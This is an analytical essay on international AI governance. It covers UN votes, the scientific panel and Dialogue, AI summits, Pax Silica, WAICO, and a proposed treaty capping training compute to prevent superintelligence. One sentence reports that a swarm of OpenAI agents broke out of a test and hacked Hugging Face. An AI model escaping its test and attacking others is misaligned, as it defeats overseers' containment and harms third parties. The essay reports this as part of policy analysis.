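Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel before Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 40 (AP, 2026). Most are AI specialists, but the list also includes Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution allows at most two members of any one nationality, and the United States and China have two each. The IAEA's board, by contrast, reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology.

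The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, but it now demanded a recorded vote, in which only it and Paraguay opposed the list. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because one of the experts was Russian.

The other 72 members did not vote. Their reasons are unknown, but some small countries have too few diplomats to follow every subject, which makes a seat less useful to them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the uneven participation in the UN's work on AI partly to differences in diplomatic capacity.

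The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. It found that nobody had a robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents, and that most AI governance was voluntary and took place inside companies. In September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test two months earlier and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Few governments have the staff to investigate such incidents themselves, so a public account from independent scientists helps them even if it makes no recommendations.

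### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. All 193 UN members were invited. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* therefore overstates attendance when it calls the Dialogue the first international AI forum in which all 193 members sat at the same table.

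Before the meeting, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups what the Dialogue should discuss. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, data and computing power a country needs to use AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI technology was the only recurring theme in the speeches on which governments might make commitments. Many speakers wanted some coordination of national rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. Governments also disagreed about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention them, and neither did Japan's or Turkey's statements.

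These priorities suggest that a wider membership moves an agenda from the dangers of AI towards access to it. Only a few states are home to companies that could build a very dangerous model. Most of the rest have a more immediate worry about depending on foreign technology or going without it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the survey compared governments with other kinds of participant, not large groups of governments with small ones. The smaller AI summits also moved away from safety between 2023 and 2025, so membership cannot be the only cause.

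Demands for access to AI do not have to push safety aside. China and India accepted the ozone treaty's limits in return for money and help with technology. Developing countries have now demanded similar help with AI, but so far nobody has offered it in exchange for limits on dangerous systems.

The main result of the meeting was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing efforts to govern AI without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that this could help smaller groups of countries make their rules compatible. A developer in a poor country might then test a model once and use the results in several markets. Costa Rica proposed that states aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents. Chatham House acknowledges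 that none of this could bind the United States or China.

The next session is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General, since Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor could not abolish the conference, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority.

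### How states divide in UN votes

Most UN decisions on AI since 2023 have passed easily. The table combines Natorski's record of General Assembly votes up to the end of 2024 with two votes from 2026.

| Subject | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
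| AI in the military | December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia |
| Members of the scientific panel | February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue (in committee) | November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 | Western governments and others |

Up to 2024, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea resisted most consistently. Natorski says they rejected multilateral governance of AI in the name of sovereignty. The United States and China were more cooperative, and each proposed a resolution in 2024 that passed without a vote. But they gathered different supporters, with about 70 states joining a "group of friends" led by the United States and Morocco and about 80 joining one led by China and Zambia. Natorski sees this as a tendency for richer and poorer countries to split.

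In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia as the other opponents. That year a General Assembly committee also voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the dangers of using AI in nuclear weapons command systems. According to the United Nations, France, Russia and Israel were among the nine. On that subject, states divided more clearly by whether they had nuclear weapons than by wealth or region.

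Russia moved from resisting UN resolutions on AI to writing one. Its draft of November 2026 supports the panel and the Dialogue, affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, and calls for technology transfer and "digital sovereignty". Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among the 79 states that voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

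Most of what has been published about this vote comes from Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN. In РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), he said critics had accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation and quoting selectively from the Dialogue's summary. He said Russia had removed the most contested passages, and that the remaining opponents disliked the draft's emphasis on helping developing countries and its concern about a few states and companies controlling the technology. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

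In August 2025, no state called for a vote on creating the panel and the Dialogue. Fifteen months later, fewer than half of the 178 delegations that took part voted for a resolution supporting them. Even a majority in the General Assembly can only call for the transfer of AI technology, because a resolution cannot oblige the governments and companies that control the technology to hand it over.

### The American objection and China's support

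The United States opposed the panel. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and ...". She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and would work with like-minded countries instead. She also complained that the panel had not been selected transparently.

The panel may not even recommend a policy, so the complaint about its authority is hard to reconcile with its powers. But the objection is mainly about what might follow. The United States, explaining its vote on military AI in 2025, warned against starting down a "path" towards centralised control of the technology. Russia's draft partly supports the worry about authoritarian influence, because the governments behind it used two consensus bodies to promote their own idea of digital sovereignty. It also shows that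 other states can resist, since 57 voted against it.

France called a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. It was the council's first meeting specifically on those risks, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five four years earlier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

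China took the opposite position, calling for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by mostly Chinese contributors, likewise proposes a system centred on the UN and criticises technology export controls.

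China has an interest in this position because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, and it can find many allies against such controls in a forum where every state has one vote. Its support for UN involvement is weaker on weapons, since it abstained on both resolutions about autonomous weapons. It has also founded its own AI organisation outside the UN, much as the United States has built Pax Silica, a grouping around the AI supply chain.

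Unlike the General Assembly and the Dialogue, the Security Council can bind every UN member. But the United States and China both have a veto there, so it could adopt rules on AI only if the two agreed. They have been discussing AI incidents in separate bilateral talks.

Developing countries share China's interest in access more than its rivalry with the United States. The Group of 77 has argued that governments should lead the process and that all of them should take part as equals. Otherwise, companies from rich countries would have a large advantage because they can afford to send experts to every meeting. But developing countries do not vote as a bloc. Paraguay sided with the United States in the vote on the panel, and India opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons.

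### Taiwan and the companies

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those companies use to train leading AI models, but it has no seat in the UN. The General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory. Taiwan therefore cannot vote on the panel or speak as a government at the Dialogue, although its decisions about chip exports may affect the development of AI more than most members' decisions do.

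Any agreement that relied on tracking advanced chips would need Taiwan's cooperation, but the UN has no normal way to negotiate with its government. Taiwan can still follow rules that it had no part in writing, and it has already restricted some technology exports on its own. The UN requires its members to be recognised states, but some other organisations do not. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it belongs to the Asia-Pacific body that evaluates countries against the money-laundering standards. In this respect, a process open to every UN member is less inclusive than some groups that choose who may join.

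The companies that build advanced AI can attend the Dialogue, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council meeting in September. But the companies have no vote and do not become parties to agreements between governments. Natorski found that across AI diplomacy, governments consult companies and campaign groups early on and then negotiate among themselves. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it.

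Bremmer and Suleyman would solve this by making companies parties to international agreements. But governments can already regulate the companies in their territory, as Chesterman notes. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so whether those two governments would enforce an agreement matters more than whether companies sign it.

### Whether weak commitments harden

Critics can fairly call the UN process talk without rules. It has produced a report, a conference and a proposal to connect other conferences, and the country with the strongest AI industry rejects the process. Supporters reply that broad, weak commitments can become stronger over time. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues that shared science makes lasting action possible, and cites aviation, which became very safe after governments created a UN agency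 for it in 1944. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety.

Human rights are a better precedent for this argument than aviation, because governments founded the aviation agency with a binding treaty. In 1948 the General Assembly adopted the non-binding Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Governments later turned most of its content into two treaties, which were adopted in 1966 and entered into force in 1976. The step from declaration to treaty was faster for torture, with a General Assembly declaration in 1975 and a binding convention in 1984.

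Even then, the rules did not always change what governments did. In a 2002 study, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway found that countries that had ratified human rights treaties did not reliably treat people better than those that had not. The political scientist Beth Simmons later found improvements, mainly in countries that were becoming democratic, where citizens could use the treaties in court or in protest. The major powers were also slow to commit. The United States ratified the treaty on civil and political rights only in 1992, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

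Earlier conventions are mixed precedents for the UN process on AI. The ozone convention led to binding limits within two years, but the climate convention eventually led to targets that each state sets for itself. Negotiators had a shared body of science in both cases, but the ozone treaty also had a powerful state pressing for limits. The UN process on AI has no equivalent while the United States opposes it.

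The process also lacks a text that could become the basis for binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights listed specific rights, so later negotiators could copy them into treaties and campaigners could measure governments against them. The Dialogue has adopted nothing comparable. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is closer, since it sets out principles that all UNESCO members adopted, though the United States was not a member at the time.

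The other difficulty is time, because it took 28 years to get from a declaration on human rights to treaties in force, and the most capable AI systems change greatly within a year. If governments in New York agree in May 2027 on common terms and a common form for reporting incidents, as Costa Rica proposed, they will at least have something specific to build on. A state that already reports incidents in that form could later accept a duty to do so, which is a much smaller step than accepting limits on what its companies may build.

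## AI groupings that choose their members

The UN's Dialogue on AI is open to every member state, but it has produced no commitments. Governments have made more specific promises in groupings where a host, a founding text or a powerful member determines who takes part. The best known are the AI summits, which began in 2023 with 28 countries and had more than 90 signatories by 2026.

### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

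The British government hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the guests. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo with 30 contributors, lists 27 countries and the European Union as guests. They included Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the summit was not limited to rich democracies, but 165 UN members were not invited.

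Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation because she thought the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak argued that a serious strategy on AI had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. China attended the first day and signed the declaration, but it did not take part in the leaders' session on the second day, where a smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies on a plan for testing new models.

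*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argues that including China was prudent because wider participation on some subjects can temper competition between rivals. The results were modest. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did sign a set of safety commitments there. China signed the declarations in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026.

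The table compares the number of countries that signed each summit's main text with what they agreed. All four texts are voluntary.

| Summit | Countries that signed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and governments will study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Governments will try to define, before the next summit, the point at which a model's risks become severe without safeguards |
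| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | AI should be open, inclusive, sustainable and safe, and more people should have access to it |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90 | Governments will widen access to AI, support local innovation and respect sovereignty |

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, for nearly opposite reasons. U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States did sign in New Delhi.

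### Whether the promises weakened as numbers grew

The promises about dangerous models became vaguer as more countries signed, but between Bletchley and Seoul, when the number of countries barely changed, they became more precise. The firmest came from companies. At Seoul, 16 firms from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

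Governments did not follow up on their plan, and the Paris declaration contained no risk thresholds. France, the host, had by then added tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed its host's national priorities. India put access to AI first, a change that Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*. However, they criticise the New Delhi declaration for not addressing human rights and for having no way to track whether governments keep their commitments.

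A rough measure suggests that the drift away from safety began before the numbers rose. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 international AI texts and bodies on how much they emphasise various principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. They then calculated an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

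A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety. Bletchley scored −1.0 and Seoul, with about as many participants, scored −0.5. South Korea, the main host at Seoul, had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. But half a point is the scale's smallest step, so another reader might have given both summits the same score.

The hosts' aims and the American election seem to have weakened the summit declarations more than the number of signatories did. Underdal's law would explain the New Delhi text well, since a declaration that both the United States and China can accept is unlikely to require much of either. But President Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, while President Trump's was hostile to regulation, so even a small summit in 2025 would probably have produced a weaker text. The causes are hard to separate, because a host that wants a large attendance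 will choose subjects that interest many governments, and there have been only four summits.

The summits also have no secretariat, so a plan made under one host can lapse under the next. Switzerland, which will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, is not obliged to revive the Seoul thresholds.

### The network of safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link these institutes, and the network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were the EU's AI Office and bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

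To take part in the network, a country needs an institute or something similar, and the existing members must accept it. Guey and colleagues classify the network as one that admits members according to shared values. China is not a member, though Chinese research bodies formed their own counterpart in 2025.

Members agreed to share research and develop common testing methods. In one joint exercise, they tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A group of only English-speaking countries would have been less likely to look for this problem. But the network has no authority over companies, and a member that finds a dangerous flaw cannot require the others to act on it.

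Testing is close to a best-shot problem, since a few capable institutes can test a model and publish the results for everyone. A small membership therefore does little harm to the science, but it may do more harm to diplomacy. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and participate less. They suggest that the network find ways to work with non-member countries.

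### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, unlike the summit declarations. The organisation's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Mexico, and opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks AI systems pose to all three and give people a way to complain if a system violates their rights.

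The states that helped negotiate the convention can sign and ratify it. Any other state needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the convention has entered into force and every existing party has agreed, so a single party could keep an applicant out. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the value of extending their cooperation to states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024). China, which took no part in the negotiations, and Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, would both need the parties' unanimous consent.

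These limits on membership did not produce especially strict rules. The United States wanted to leave private companies out of the convention, while the EU wanted to cover them. Under the compromise, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for companies it may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. Underdal's law can hold even in a small group, because one reluctant state can weaken a text if the others want its signature badly enough.

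A narrower membership does not guarantee speed. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, but by late 2025 no signatory had ratified it.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the founding declaration, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The State Department described the first participants as home to leading companies and investors in that supply chain. To join, a country therefore has to offer something useful and be a partner the United States trusts. Unlike the UN, Pax Silica can accommodate Taiwan, whose officials attended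 the launch as guests.

An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes Pax Silica as a non-binding political declaration that had 26 signatories by November 2026. That month ten of them signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The ten were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

These ten promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They also agreed on a framework for protecting the ports, energy systems and communications networks that the supply chain relies on, and called for coordinated action against "economic coercion". As in Barrett's model, fewer states accepted the more demanding terms. The wider group formed before its most committed members went further, which is not the order Downs, Rocke and Barsoom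 recommended.

Pax Silica leaves out China, the supplier its members depend on most for raw materials. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Members can restrict access to their advanced chips but cannot quickly replace China's refineries.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

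China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry official said at the time that any willing government could join. Under that rule, governments decide for themselves whether to join. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on an entertainment website, includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa but no member of the G7 or the EU.

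Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Standard put the number of signatories at 37 in November, while EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives 38. China became the first country to ratify the agreement that month, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

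The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026) lists some of its main functions as bringing technical standards closer together, making systems work together and encouraging open-source development. None of these forms of cooperation would require a member to restrain its own developers.

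UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that opened the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). WAICO's entry rule comes closer to that ideal than Pax Silica's does, but membership means little without influence over decisions. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is the depositary of its founding agreement. A month before the signing, Guey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet specified who would pay for it or how members would make decisions.

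Guey and colleagues see two approaches to membership. Western-led bodies screen applicants for shared values, accepting a smaller membership to gain cohesion. WAICO is designed to admit any sovereign state, so it has to accept weaker common principles. They found no established organisation that combined this open entry with an agenda centred on development and sovereignty. WAICO scored +2.0 on their index, compared with −1.5 for the Council of Europe's convention and 0 for the new UN bodies. However, they based WAICO's score on its founders' statements, which tend to be broader than a negotiated treaty. Their sample of 15 is also small, given that there are more than a hundred AI bodies.

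The table compares the two newest groupings as they stood in November 2026.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Reported size | 26 signatories | 37 or 38 signatories |
| Who may join | Partners with a role in the AI supply chain | Any willing government |
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, awaiting most ratifications |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies and protect technology | Wider access, common standards and joint development |

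### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings, as The Standard notes. Neither requires its members to stay out of the other, and their stated subjects overlap little. Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of minerals, and Kazakhstan has large deposits of uranium, tungsten and other metals. WAICO offers exchanges of technology and expertise. According to a notice described in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, Kazakhstan joined WAICO to gain access to these exchanges and narrow the technological gap, and the organisation's work is limited to civilian AI.

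Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, added a political reason, saying that states now compete to help shape international rules as well as for talent, computing power and data (Profit.kz, *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*, 2026). A middle-sized country that does not know which grouping's rules will prevail has good reason to help write both sets.

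Countries can belong to both groupings largely because neither yet requires much of its members, and this could become harder if either required more. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. A promise to keep sensitive AI technology from leaking to rivals would be awkward for a country that had joined WAICO to exchange technology with China and Russia.

When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department had already answered a similar charge when it launched Pax Silica. It said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country but to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others.

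China's charge is accurate about the membership. China is the most important of those suppliers, so it could hardly join a grouping meant to reduce dependence on it. But the United States is right that members remain free to deal with Beijing. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The United States is also discussing AI incidents with China.

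### A proposal for a smaller track within the summits

Pax Silica and WAICO each leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to have a small core that included both. In a memo written before the Paris summit, they proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would cover governance of the most capable AI systems, and Track 2 would let a wider set of countries discuss how to use AI in the public interest.

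They suggest several criteria for admission to Track 1:

- national AI capabilities
- legal authority over the organisations that develop the most advanced AI
- a concentration of expert talent
- AI regulation, either established or in development

These criteria would select members by capability rather than political alignment. The memo's provisional list has 15 countries and the EU. It includes the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and five EU member states, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Brazil is missing, although developing regulation is one of the criteria and its Senate had approved an AI bill in December 2024. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

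Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group can agree on specific measures more easily, and that poorer countries already have a voice on broader AI questions at the UN. They also point out that no other forum focuses on the most capable systems. They acknowledge that critics may see the core group as elitist and want members to review the criteria periodically so that other countries can qualify later.

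The core group would have a lot of power over everyone else. Its members would choose the host from among themselves, set the Track 1 agenda, and run the steering committee, which could propose guests for Track 2. A country in Track 2 could therefore attend for years without any say over the rules for advanced AI.

The memo cites the ozone treaty as evidence that a narrow scope helps an agreement succeed. The treaty's scope was narrow, but any state could join from the start. Its example supports keeping the summits focused on advanced AI but does not support restricting who may join.

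### Different members for different tasks

The Carnegie paper makes a broader case for mixed membership. It argues that a single organisation is unlikely to be able to govern AI and predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no common authority above them. These institutions would have four main tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. Some of this work calls for universal membership, but other parts may be feasible only among countries that share values, have the relevant technical ability or can act quickly. The paper also recommends that some bodies give companies and campaign groups formal membership.

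Safety research suits a small group because only the best effort counts. A programme to spread the benefits of AI has to include the countries that lack them. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem, in which one state's failure can undo the efforts of the rest, and the states involved may distrust each other. A club of like-minded countries is therefore badly suited to it, unless its members control something outsiders need, such as chips.

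Carnegie acknowledges two drawbacks of separate institutions. They may leave gaps or duplicate one another's work, and nobody has the authority to coordinate them. A government that dislikes one can also turn to another or create a rival. The paper predates Pax Silica and WAICO. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as such a rival.

Separating the tasks also makes it harder to trade concessions on one for gains on another. China and India accepted the ozone treaty's limits in return for money. Developing countries cannot easily accept limits on advanced AI in return for access to it if one grouping discusses the limits and another discusses access. The two-track plan has this weakness too, because it puts governance in one track and public benefits in the other.

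### Rules written before others arrive

Countries outside a club object that its members can settle the rules before anyone else has a say. The money-laundering standards are the clearest example, but the same thing has happened on a small scale with AI. In 2023 the OECD, which then had 38 mostly rich members, revised its definition of an AI system. The EU based the definition in its AI Act on that text, and the Council of Europe's negotiators used it in their convention. A company in Nigeria that wants to sell AI software in Europe must check whether its product meets a definition that its government had no part in writing.

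The OECD's definition was reasonable, and a definition does little harm by itself. The concern is greater for decisions that distribute costs, such as which tests a model must pass, who may carry them out and which countries' results are accepted. A country without an approved testing institute might have to send its models abroad and pay foreign experts to test them.

Defenders of clubs reply that somebody has to start, and that members can change the rules when others join. China and India won changes to the ozone treaty because it could not work without them. Kazakhstan can bargain with its minerals, and Taiwan with its chips. A country without minerals, chips or AI companies of its own will find it much harder to change rules that a club has already agreed.

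## Proposals to limit advanced AI worldwide, starting from a few states

None of the AI groups that governments have formed so far limits how capable a model its members may build. Several researchers have designed agreements that would set such limits. Most start with a few powerful states and then use benefits, trade restrictions or force to bring in the others.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty of 15 articles. The institute is an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build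 one safely, which could take decades.

### A halt for every country, run by two

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt "must extend to all countries", because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

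Every country would have to obey the treaty, but the United States and China would control it. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, and either government could veto that body's decisions. The two could also agree to amend the treaty for everyone without ratification by the other members. Those members could recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict.

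Scher and colleagues liken this council to the IAEA's governing board, but that board has 35 members from every region and can decide by vote. A council of two states with vetoes is closer to a UN Security Council without its elected members. Scher and colleagues want a small council so that changes need approval from fewer governments and can take effect sooner. They leave room for more members and expect states with leverage over AI to bargain for seats.

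One proposal is to cover Taiwan's chip factories by copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Limits on training runs and chips

The draft measures a training run by its floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Members would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of those models are free to download and nobody could recall them.

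By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, including V3, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also expect better methods to produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

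Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in a declared facility open to inspectors, so that they could find and monitor the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them.

The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger clusters and adds 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025. The prices cover only the chips.

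| H100 chips | Price | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

These limits would weaken quickly if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips.

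### What members receive and what refusers face

Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once their leaders understand the danger. Members could make AI chips, own them and buy them from one another, all under supervision. The states on the council would pay the treaty's regular budget. But a member could buy chip-making equipment only if both the United States and China agreed, so the treaty would tend to preserve the current division between states that make chips and states that buy them.

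Members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. The draft would still let non-members rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though members could cut off this access too. If a state seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

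The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 could therefore face measures meant for a threat to human survival, even though anyone can already download V3.

Leaving would not free a state from the limits either. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear treaty, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it left. If it later broke the limits, it would still face Protective Actions, which could include bombing its data centres. In Barrett's model, a large enough penalty for staying out can keep every state in a strict agreement, and no regime in force has a penalty as large as this one. However, a state that complied only to avoid being bombed would not really be taking part by choice.

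### Certifying each state's rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes relying on trade instead of force. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each state's regulation of AI. It would not license individual companies, which would still answer to their own governments. A state could lose its certificate if its rules were too weak or it failed to enforce them.

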